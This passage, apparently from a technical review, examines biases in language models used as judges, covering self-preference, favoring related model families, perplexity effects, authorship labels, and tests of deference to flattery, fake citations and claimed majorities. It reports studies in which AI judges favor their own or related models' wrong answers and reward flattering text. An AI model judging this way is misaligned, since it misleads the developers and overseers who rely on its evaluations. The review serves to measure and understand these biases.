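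Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score was 25.6 points before chat training and 0.2 after it. Self-preference may therefore arise in pretraining, but the model was probably also a poorer judge before chat training, so guessing could account for part of the 25.6 points.

Reasoning ability had no consistent effect on self-preference. Of three models that all start from Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary chat version scored 2.6 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8 and QwQ-32B scored 0.6. QwQ's score is hard to interpret because its answers were labeled better in 92.4% of pairs, which limited its score to at most 7.6 points, however biased it was.

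The labels matched human judgments on only 74 of 100 pairs, and a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like self-preference.

### Errors when the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the need for another model's opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders. The researchers then took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and computed two rates:

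$$\text{justified share} = \frac{\text{own answer picked and correct}}{\text{own answer picked}} = \frac{55}{70} = 78.6\%$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{own answer picked but wrong}}{\text{own answer wrong}} = \frac{15}{40} = 37.5\%$$

The two rates measure different things, so a judge can score high on both. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were justified. Yet when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, compared with 55% across all pairs. The justified share was high despite this because the model was seldom wrong. On MMLU, it picked its own wrong answer over a right one 73% of the time, compared with 52% for its own answers across all pairs.

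Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But on MATH500 and MMLU, these models also tended to have higher harmful rates. A developer who sees only the high overall accuracy could miss that the judge is least reliable on its own mistakes.

The harmful rate doesn't show that authorship causes these errors. A model that solves a problem incorrectly will probably also misjudge answers to it, and might accept the same mistake from any other model.

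### Controlling for hard questions

Showing the same pairs to an outside judge of equal skill can help separate self-preference from ordinary error. Suppose the outside judge wrongly favors the first judge's answer in 12 of the 40 pairs where that answer is worse, or 30%. The first judge's harmful rate was 37.5%, so 7.5 points are specific to judging its own work. The other 30 points, four fifths of the rate, reflect errors that the outside judge makes too.

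The 7.5 points come from only three verdicts. Even if the two judges agreed on every other pair, a split of 3 to 0 would arise by chance a quarter of the time. At the same rates, a tester would need at least 80 pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, which means about 200 pairs in all, to get a statistically significant result.

The alternative is to keep the judge and replace the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took each question on which the judge's answer had lost to an opponent's, and found another model's answer that had also lost to that opponent. They then measured

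$$T = \mathbb{E}\left[s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{other model's losing answer})\right]$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge gives an answer against the opponent. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should favor both losing answers equally and $T$ should be zero.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies this way, including the two just described, using 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, they attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

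The rerun also changes the apparent effect of model size. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent.

| Judge size (billions of parameters) | Probability for its own losing answers | Probability for other models' losing answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
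| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge gives every losing answer a probability of about one half, which suggests that its DBG score of 41.7 points came from guessing. Larger judges make fewer errors in favor of their own answers, but more of those errors depend on whose answer it is.

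The average of 89.6% doesn't show this variation. It appears to be a simple average of the percentage reductions in separate experiments. Some judges favored their own losing answers less than other models' losing answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by 20.0 points on MATH500, where it had only 20 wrong answers, and by 19.3 points on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B favored its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU. Hard questions explain most of what the earlier studies measured, but several of the larger models still show a clear bias.

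The control is imperfect because two answers can lose to the same opponent and still differ in quality. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same incorrect answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

The control also weakens the evidence that written reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had lower rates of harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before the verdict. In the controlled comparison, the effect was inconsistent, and reasoning tended to increase self-preference among the Qwen judges.

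### Objective rubrics

Judges increasingly grade against rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that an answer either meets or fails. In principle, narrow criteria leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. They used criteria that a program can check, so each verdict could be compared with a reliable reference label. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas". For another, LiveCodeBench, the judges decided whether code would pass each test.

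The measure divides two error rates:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

Dividing by the second rate corrects for a judge that is lenient with everyone. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If the judge in the example wrongly favored 30% of unrelated models' worse answers, its ratio would be 37.5 / 30, or 1.25.

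On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the largest was 1.47 and only two were statistically significant. Restricting the judges to a true or false value for each criterion didn't eliminate the bias where it occurred. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, even though 97% of its verdicts there were accurate. The ratio can be large even when a judge passes few of its own failures, if it passes almost none of other models'. A strong programmer's ratio may also be high because its mistakes are subtler and harder for any judge to catch. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed it. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, though it was zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio dropped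 from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group and 1.98 in the next, neither clearly different from 1. Difficulty therefore explains much of GPT-oss-120B's apparent bias but not GPT-5's.

There was no sign that more reasoning reduced self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy increased from 0.84 at the default setting to 0.92 at high reasoning effort, while its self-preference ratio increased from 0.98 to 1.63. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase in the ratio may be due to chance.

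The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and includes subjective criteria such as tone. No program checks these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. Relative to that reference, and after adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges had ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, which means they graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

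The ratio also depends on which models the judge is compared with. When the researchers compared each judge only with models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench fell from 1.54 to 1.38, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Changing the comparison models can therefore move a ratio close to 1 from below 1 to above it, or the reverse.

Pombal and colleagues also had the open models judge IFEval answers in pairs and found considerably more self-preference than with rubrics or direct scores. Pairwise judging may make the bias worse because the judge compares its own answer directly with another model's.

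### The same answer ranked by different judges

Comparing judges on an identical answer removes differences in quality entirely, and it works even where no reference labels exist. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

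$$\text{ARB} = (\text{average rank from outside judges}) - (\text{rank from the author})$$

First place is rank 1, so a positive value means the author ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. With two answers, ranks carry the same information as picks. In the example's 40 pairs where the judge's own answer is worse, the judge gives that answer an average rank of 1.625 and the outside judge gives it 1.700. The difference is 0.075, the same 7.5 points as before.

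By this measure, all eight models ranked their own answers too favorably, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with Sol's win rate, its bias implies that Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7.

Other measures gave a different picture of the same judges:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Own score minus outside judges' score (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
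|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Terra scored its own answers more harshly than the other judges did, yet ranked them far higher. Strict scoring of every answer would explain the low scores without affecting the ranks. Qwen3.5-122B's answers were among the weakest, so it seldom picked them, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

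Answer Rank Bias also has a ceiling. The outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could have ranked them at most about one place higher. Its bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so the scores don't show that Opus is less biased than Terra.

The measure also slightly overstates the effect. When an outside judge moves its own answer up the list, it pushes other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more generous to their own answers by comparison. If every judge moved its own answer up by the same amount, the true shift would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22.

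Ansari and colleagues then changed the judging conditions without changing the answers. Removing the scoring rubric on 100 of the questions left the average bias almost the same, at 1.26 places. On 200 questions, telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding the names therefore does little to stop judges from favoring their own work.

The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations between one model acting as a physician and another as a patient. It was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on conversation length. Qwen3.5-122B fell from the best overall rank after two turns to the worst after eight. Its own-answer win rate also fell, from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive.

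The measure can't show which judges are right. If Sol understood medicine better than the other seven judges, some of its higher rankings could be justified. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study has no clinical reference labels yet. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and the researchers ran each judging condition only once.

### Preference for related models

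A judge may also favor other models from its own family, which developers often train on similar data. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers on average 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. However, this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't establish that judges favor other models in their family.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, removed that overlap by never having a judge rate its own output. They collected 9,312 pairwise judgments on 194 prompts from four older open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the researchers averaged these scores over both answer orders to get the support each family received.

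Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families has the same flaw as a win rate, because it mixes self-preference with answer quality. The Qwen judges gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judges gave Yi answers 0.497 and the rest 0.501, which suggests no bias. But Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst. Across the four families, the difference between the two scores had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

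The corrected measure keeps the family of the answers fixed and compares judges:

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

where $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judges from family $j$ give to answers from family $f$. The other judges gave Qwen answers 0.544 and Yi answers 0.421. The lift is therefore 7.6 points for both families. It was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

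Human labels support the result. Two human raters agreed on a verdict for 248 of the pairs, and adding that verdict to the statistical model didn't reduce the family effect. But the raters often disagreed on other pairs, so small differences in quality may remain.

The 6.7-point lift may also understate the effect. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers changed places, and each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any family preference on that pair. The lift was 21.1 points on the pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs aren't a random sample, so that figure isn't a corrected estimate.

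Family effects also appeared with objective rubrics. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, and about 6 times as likely to pass its own. Stopping a model from judging its own answers may therefore leave much of the bias in place if it still judges answers from its family. Judges from the same family can also distort the measurement of self-preference. In the medical study, one of the seven outside judges always came from the author's family. If that judge shared the author's preference, it ranked the answer too high and made the measured self-preference look smaller.

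## Why judges favor text like their own

Some judges favor their own answers, or those of their model family, even after researchers control for quality and difficulty. In most of these tests the prompt didn't say who wrote each answer, so something in the answers must affect the verdict. The judge may recognize its own writing, or it may favor any text it finds easy to predict, which its own text usually is. These explanations are hard to separate because a model might recognize its writing by how predictable it is. But only the second would explain why a judge might favor another author's answer for its familiar style without mistaking the answer for its own.

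### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they can tell it is theirs. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can distinguish its own text from other text, not that it has a notion of itself. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, all long out of date. Each model summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed the model its own summary of an article beside one by another model or a human. They asked in one prompt which summary it had written, and in a separate prompt which it preferred.

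The models could answer only "1" or "2". The researchers read the probabilities of those two tokens and averaged them over both orders, so a score of 0.5 means chance. GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The other two models were close to chance at recognition. GPT-4 had both the best recognition and the strongest preference, but it was also a better model in many other respects, and it may have preferred its own summaries because they were better.

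To vary how well a single model recognizes its own text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. They used pairs of summaries from 500 articles to teach each model to pick out its own, then tested it on the remaining 500 articles. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

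| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary, trained on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own summary, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

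Training the model to recognize its own text improved its recognition and increased its preference for that text, even on the collection it had not trained on. Llama 2's results are less clear. Panickssery and colleagues state that both models exceeded 90% recognition accuracy after training on 500 examples, but in their detailed results, Llama 2's recognition scores are between 0.45 and 0.79.

The control models fall on the same line as the others, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning itself did not distort the relationship. The length control suggests another explanation. On CNN/DailyMail, the model trained to pick the longer summary scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference, presumably because GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter. One would expect scores this close if the model picked the longer summary regardless of the question. The model trained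 on recognition may likewise pick its own summary even when asked which is better. The experiment would then show that a trained habit carries over from one question to another, but not that recognition drives the verdicts of an ordinary judge, which has had no such training.

Some evidence comes from before fine-tuning, when GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its preference for that summary on individual XSUM pairs. A third factor, such as clarity, could also produce this correlation if the model tends both to prefer clear summaries and to claim them as its own. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis and that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. They suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it, then checking whether the preference disappears.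 That would be a better test, but paraphrasing also changes how predictable the text is, so the test couldn't by itself separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity.

### Familiarity

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

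where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading everything before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. An answer whose three tokens each had a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2.

A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity under that model. Stock phrases, text in the main language of its training data, and answers from models with similar training usually do too. If judges favor low-perplexity text, they should favor all of these, and self-preference is one case of a wider bias.

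Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favor familiar text, measured by its low perplexity to the judge. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each one. Four of the six judges in this analysis favored lower-perplexity answers more strongly than the voters did. At the same difference in perplexity, those four judges picked their own answers about as often as they picked other models' answers. This supports familiarity over self-recognition as the explanation, because authorship seemed to add little once perplexity was accounted for.

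However, the six judges were weak models from 2023. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't test the explanation on it because they could not obtain its perplexities. They later found that several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also followed perplexity more than people did. The data had no human votes on those models' own answers, so that comparison can't show whether authorship matters.

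Wataoka and colleagues also suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may favor the one that better follows its own policies. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects. The human voter preferred the direct list, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own answer. If the suggestion is right, a judge whose chat training rewarded disclaimers would also reward them in other models' answers, however predictable the wording was. The suggestion is more a hypothesis than a finding, since it rests on a few examples.

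Awuni and colleagues later measured familiarity in their study of four model families, using perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text more predictable. Answers from the judge's own family had an average perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. With controls for quality, length and other features, the odds that a judge supported an answer were 1.35 times as high when the answer came from its own family. Also controlling for the difference in predictability lowered this ratio to 1.12, a 61% reduction on the log-odds scale. The remaining family effect was statistically significant.

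Awuni and colleagues call the 61% figure descriptive. It doesn't measure how much of the family preference is caused by familiarity. Answers from one family share features other than predictability, and a judge may react to one of those instead. Low perplexity would then partly be a marker of family membership. The researchers included a general measure of similarity in style and meaning, which had no detectable effect, but it doesn't capture surface features such as lists or hedging.

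*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether perplexity could explain a preference for certain languages. Judges received one correct and one incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, in English and 14 other languages. They could return only "1" or "2", and the prompt instructed them to disregard the language of the answers. When the question was in English, most judges still favored English answers.

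English dominates the training data of most models, so familiarity could plausibly explain this. An answer can also have high perplexity just because the judge would have worded it differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, then computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open judge built for multilingual use, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these correlations shows that perplexity alone accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

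Zhou and colleagues then compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that also included the language. Including the language improved the prediction, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole cause. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if both were in English.

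The researchers warn that errors in their perplexity estimates could make perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity could also look more important than it is, because a judge that knows the answer to a question will find the correct option more predictable, so some of the correlation may reflect knowledge rather than bias. The study gives good reason to doubt that perplexity explains every preference for familiar-looking text. But because it varied language and not authorship, it leaves open how far perplexity explains self-preference.

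### Authorship labels

A judge may also respond to the authorship stated in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., August 2026) reports an experiment that separates the stated author from the true one. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Since no model wrote any of the sentences, a judge could not recognize its own phrasing. The selections still differed by model, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

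The judges first scored the selections without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score, but many of those selections also scored well with other judges. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, judges favored their own by 0.18 points. The difference fell to 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly all selections similar scores. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was not significant, but it varied considerably from judge to judge. An average near zero could therefore include some judges that favor their own selections and others that mark them down.

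Chae and colleagues treat this result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong. All the sentences came from the same pool and appeared in random order, so their perplexity probably depended little on whether the judge had selected them. If self-preference depends on perplexity, we would expect little of it here.

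For the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when it saw no labels. The judge then scored each one twice over, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", with three repetitions of each. The average scores were:

| True source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
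| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the scores by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored about equally, so the near-zero effect of the true source mainly confirms that the matching worked. The effect of the label is reliable because each selection appeared under both labels.

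All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, without lowering them under the "other" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but by more under the "other" label.

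A second test used complete research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Greater generosity alone would not explain the lower feasibility scores. The label may bring in a stereotype of what a language model is good and bad at, though the study did not test this.

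When a label names a real model, the judge may also respond to that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them. When Ansari and colleagues named the model that wrote each text in their medical study, self-preference fell slightly instead of rising. This is possibly because a model doesn't reliably connect its product name with itself, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous.

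### Shared origins

Familiarity can explain why a judge favors other models in its family, if models with similar training write text that is predictable to all of them. Recognition and "own" labels can't easily explain this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), as summarized by Awuni and colleagues, found that judges favor models that behave like them. The judges may prefer those models' style, or they may share their mistakes. A judge that has learned the same false claim as another model will accept that claim from it, even without preferring its style.

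Similarity can also come from the training data. Developers often train a new model on answers that an existing model wrote. If they then use the existing model as the judge, it grades text that it helped to shape. *Preference Leakage* (2025) addresses this overlap between the judge and the source of the training data. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't rule out the overlap, because developers can train on answers from other companies' models. Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, treat response style and post-training data as factors that developers might change to reduce self-preference.

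Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for family preferences among 12 multimodal models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored every model's captions, which gave about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the overall scores of each model's captions. All 12 models still scored their own captions higher than the other judges did on average.

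Four of the models build on language models from the Qwen family. In nine of the 12 pairings where one of these four judged another, the judge was more favorable than the average judge. Of all possible groups of four models, only one had a higher count. One of the four, Molmo, comes from a different developer and has no "Qwen" in its name, so a tester who checks only product names could miss the connection.

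What related models share is clearer in the LLaVA family. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

Koyama and colleagues think these shared parts are the likely cause, but their experiment did not vary them. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the shared data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from separate companies, also strongly favored each other. Overlapping training data could explain this too, but the developers have not disclosed enough to check.

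### What the explanations predict for restricted verdicts

Familiarity affects the judge as it reads the answers, so it should still have an effect when the verdict is restricted. The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this prediction, since perplexity was related to preference even though their judges returned only a single digit. They didn't run the same judges with written explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether explanations would have strengthened or weakened the relationship.

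Similarly, the link between recognition and preference doesn't seem to depend on the judge writing that an answer looks like its own. The models in the 2024 recognition study also returned only a digit, which left no room for such a statement, and GPT-4 still preferred its own summaries.

A developer can, however, block an effect that depends on a visible label by removing the label. Restricting the verdict does not reliably block it. Panickssery and colleagues also labeled the two summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels, still allowing only "1" or "2" as an answer. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly chose the summary that was labeled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. The judges in the August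 2026 experiment wrote short justifications, so we can only infer that current models would respond to labels in the same way when giving a restricted verdict.

Removing a label also fails when the structure of the task reveals the author. In self-refinement, for example, a model reviews and improves its own draft. If the draft appears in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, that placement works as an "own" label even when no sentence names the author.

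Decision models would allow a sharper test of the familiarity explanation, because they write no answers and so have no text of their own to prefer. Perplexity Decider starts from Qwen3.8-27B, so answers from Qwen models may still be unusually predictable to it. If familiarity drives the bias, Decider should favor those answers over equally good ones from other families, unless its further training has removed the tendency. This prediction is an inference that none of the experiments described here tests.

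## Testing for deference to confident, flattering or popular answers

A judge may favor an answer because of how it sounds or what other people supposedly think of it, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers call all of this sycophancy, but the word covers three separate tendencies, and each needs its own test. For example, a user might write, "I'm sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Am I right?" and receive one answer that says no and another that says yes. A judge could pick the wrong answer because it agrees with the user, because it sounds certain and cites a book, or because the prompt mentions that most people preferred it.

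| What the judge may defer to | What the tester changes | What counts as deference |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of the user, or agreement with the user | Rewrites an answer so that it praises the user or agrees more | The judge picks the flattering version more often than human raters do |
| An answer's tone, certainty or citations | Adds the cue to the worse answer in one run and to the better answer in another | The verdict changes more often than on a plain repetition |
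| Someone else's stated opinion about the answers | Leaves both answers alone and adds the opinion elsewhere in the prompt | The verdict moves toward the opinion more often than on a plain repetition |

A judge can have one of these tendencies without the others. Lukassen and colleagues tested five chat models from 2026 and found that claims of majority support did not bias any of them, but the models still reacted to an emotional tone.

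### Flattery and agreement

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a tester can't count every agreeable verdict as an error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, in which a response validates a claim when the context calls for correction. Their method first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Likewise, a judge that prefers the agreeable answer makes a mistake only if that answer is worse.

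*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. Those models are long out of date, but later judge models also favored flattery.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a language model rewrite an answer to each question so that it agreed excessively with the user, then rewrite that version to remove the flattery. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

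Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while human raters preferred it in about 50%. A judge that picks the flattering version in 80 of 100 pairs must disagree with such raters on at least 30. Equal rates wouldn't guarantee agreement, because the judge and the raters could each pick the flattering version 50 times but on opposite halves of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model's choice differed from the human majority. Four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did but disagreed with them on a substantial share of pairs.

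Newer models have since replaced all three judges. The rewrites also changed several things at once. In one example, the flattering version both praised the user's question and exaggerated how well exercise works, so a preference for it could reflect praise, agreement or enthusiasm. A cleaner test of agreement would keep both answers word for word and change only the opinion in the user's question. A judge asked to assess accuracy should give the same verdict whichever opinion the user holds.

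Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a common explanation for the bias, that people reward flattery when they rate training examples, and found only a weak tendency in three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human ratings can therefore teach a model to favor flattery, but how strongly they do so depends on who rates the answers and what instructions the raters are given.

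A judge's instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with rubrics that de-emphasized those values. The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Even so, if a rubric favors "supportive" answers, a judge may look sycophantic when it is only following instructions.

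### How CALM adds its cues

The most widely reused tests of tone, citations and claimed majorities come from CALM, a benchmark that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* It covers 12 biases. For most of them, the judge compares two answers, one of which is better according to the dataset. Software then changes one thing in the prompt, and the judge compares the answers again.

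For the authority test, a language model invents a book reference, a web address or a quotation and attaches it to one answer. In Ye and colleagues' example, the reference is to a nonexistent textbook on comparing decimals. For the sentiment test, a language model rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while trying to preserve its meaning. The majority test, which CALM calls "bandwagon", adds a sentence to the instructions, such as a claim that 90% of people believe one answer is better, and leaves the answers unchanged.

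CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Ye and colleagues also report the consistency rate, but they don't subtract the robustness rate from it to get the excess. The table gives this excess, in percentage points, for four of their six judges.

| Judge | Emotional tone | Claimed majority | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
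| GPT-4-Turbo | 33.7 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 33.9 | 30.5 | 5.0 |

Subtracting the repetition baseline matters most for GPT-4-Turbo. It changed 14.4% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated unchanged and 15.4% when a fake citation was added, a difference of only one percentage point. The figures for majorities and citations are approximate, because Ye and colleagues measured repetition on the whole dataset of 439 questions but ran these two tests on 150 of them.

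These four judges are now outdated, but when Lukassen and colleagues reran the tests in October 2026, the newer chat models reacted to tone and citations at least as much as the 2024 models had.

### Why it matters which answer carries the cue

A fake citation could make a judge more or less likely to favor the answer that contains it. The effect on accuracy depends on which of these happens and on whether that answer is the better one.

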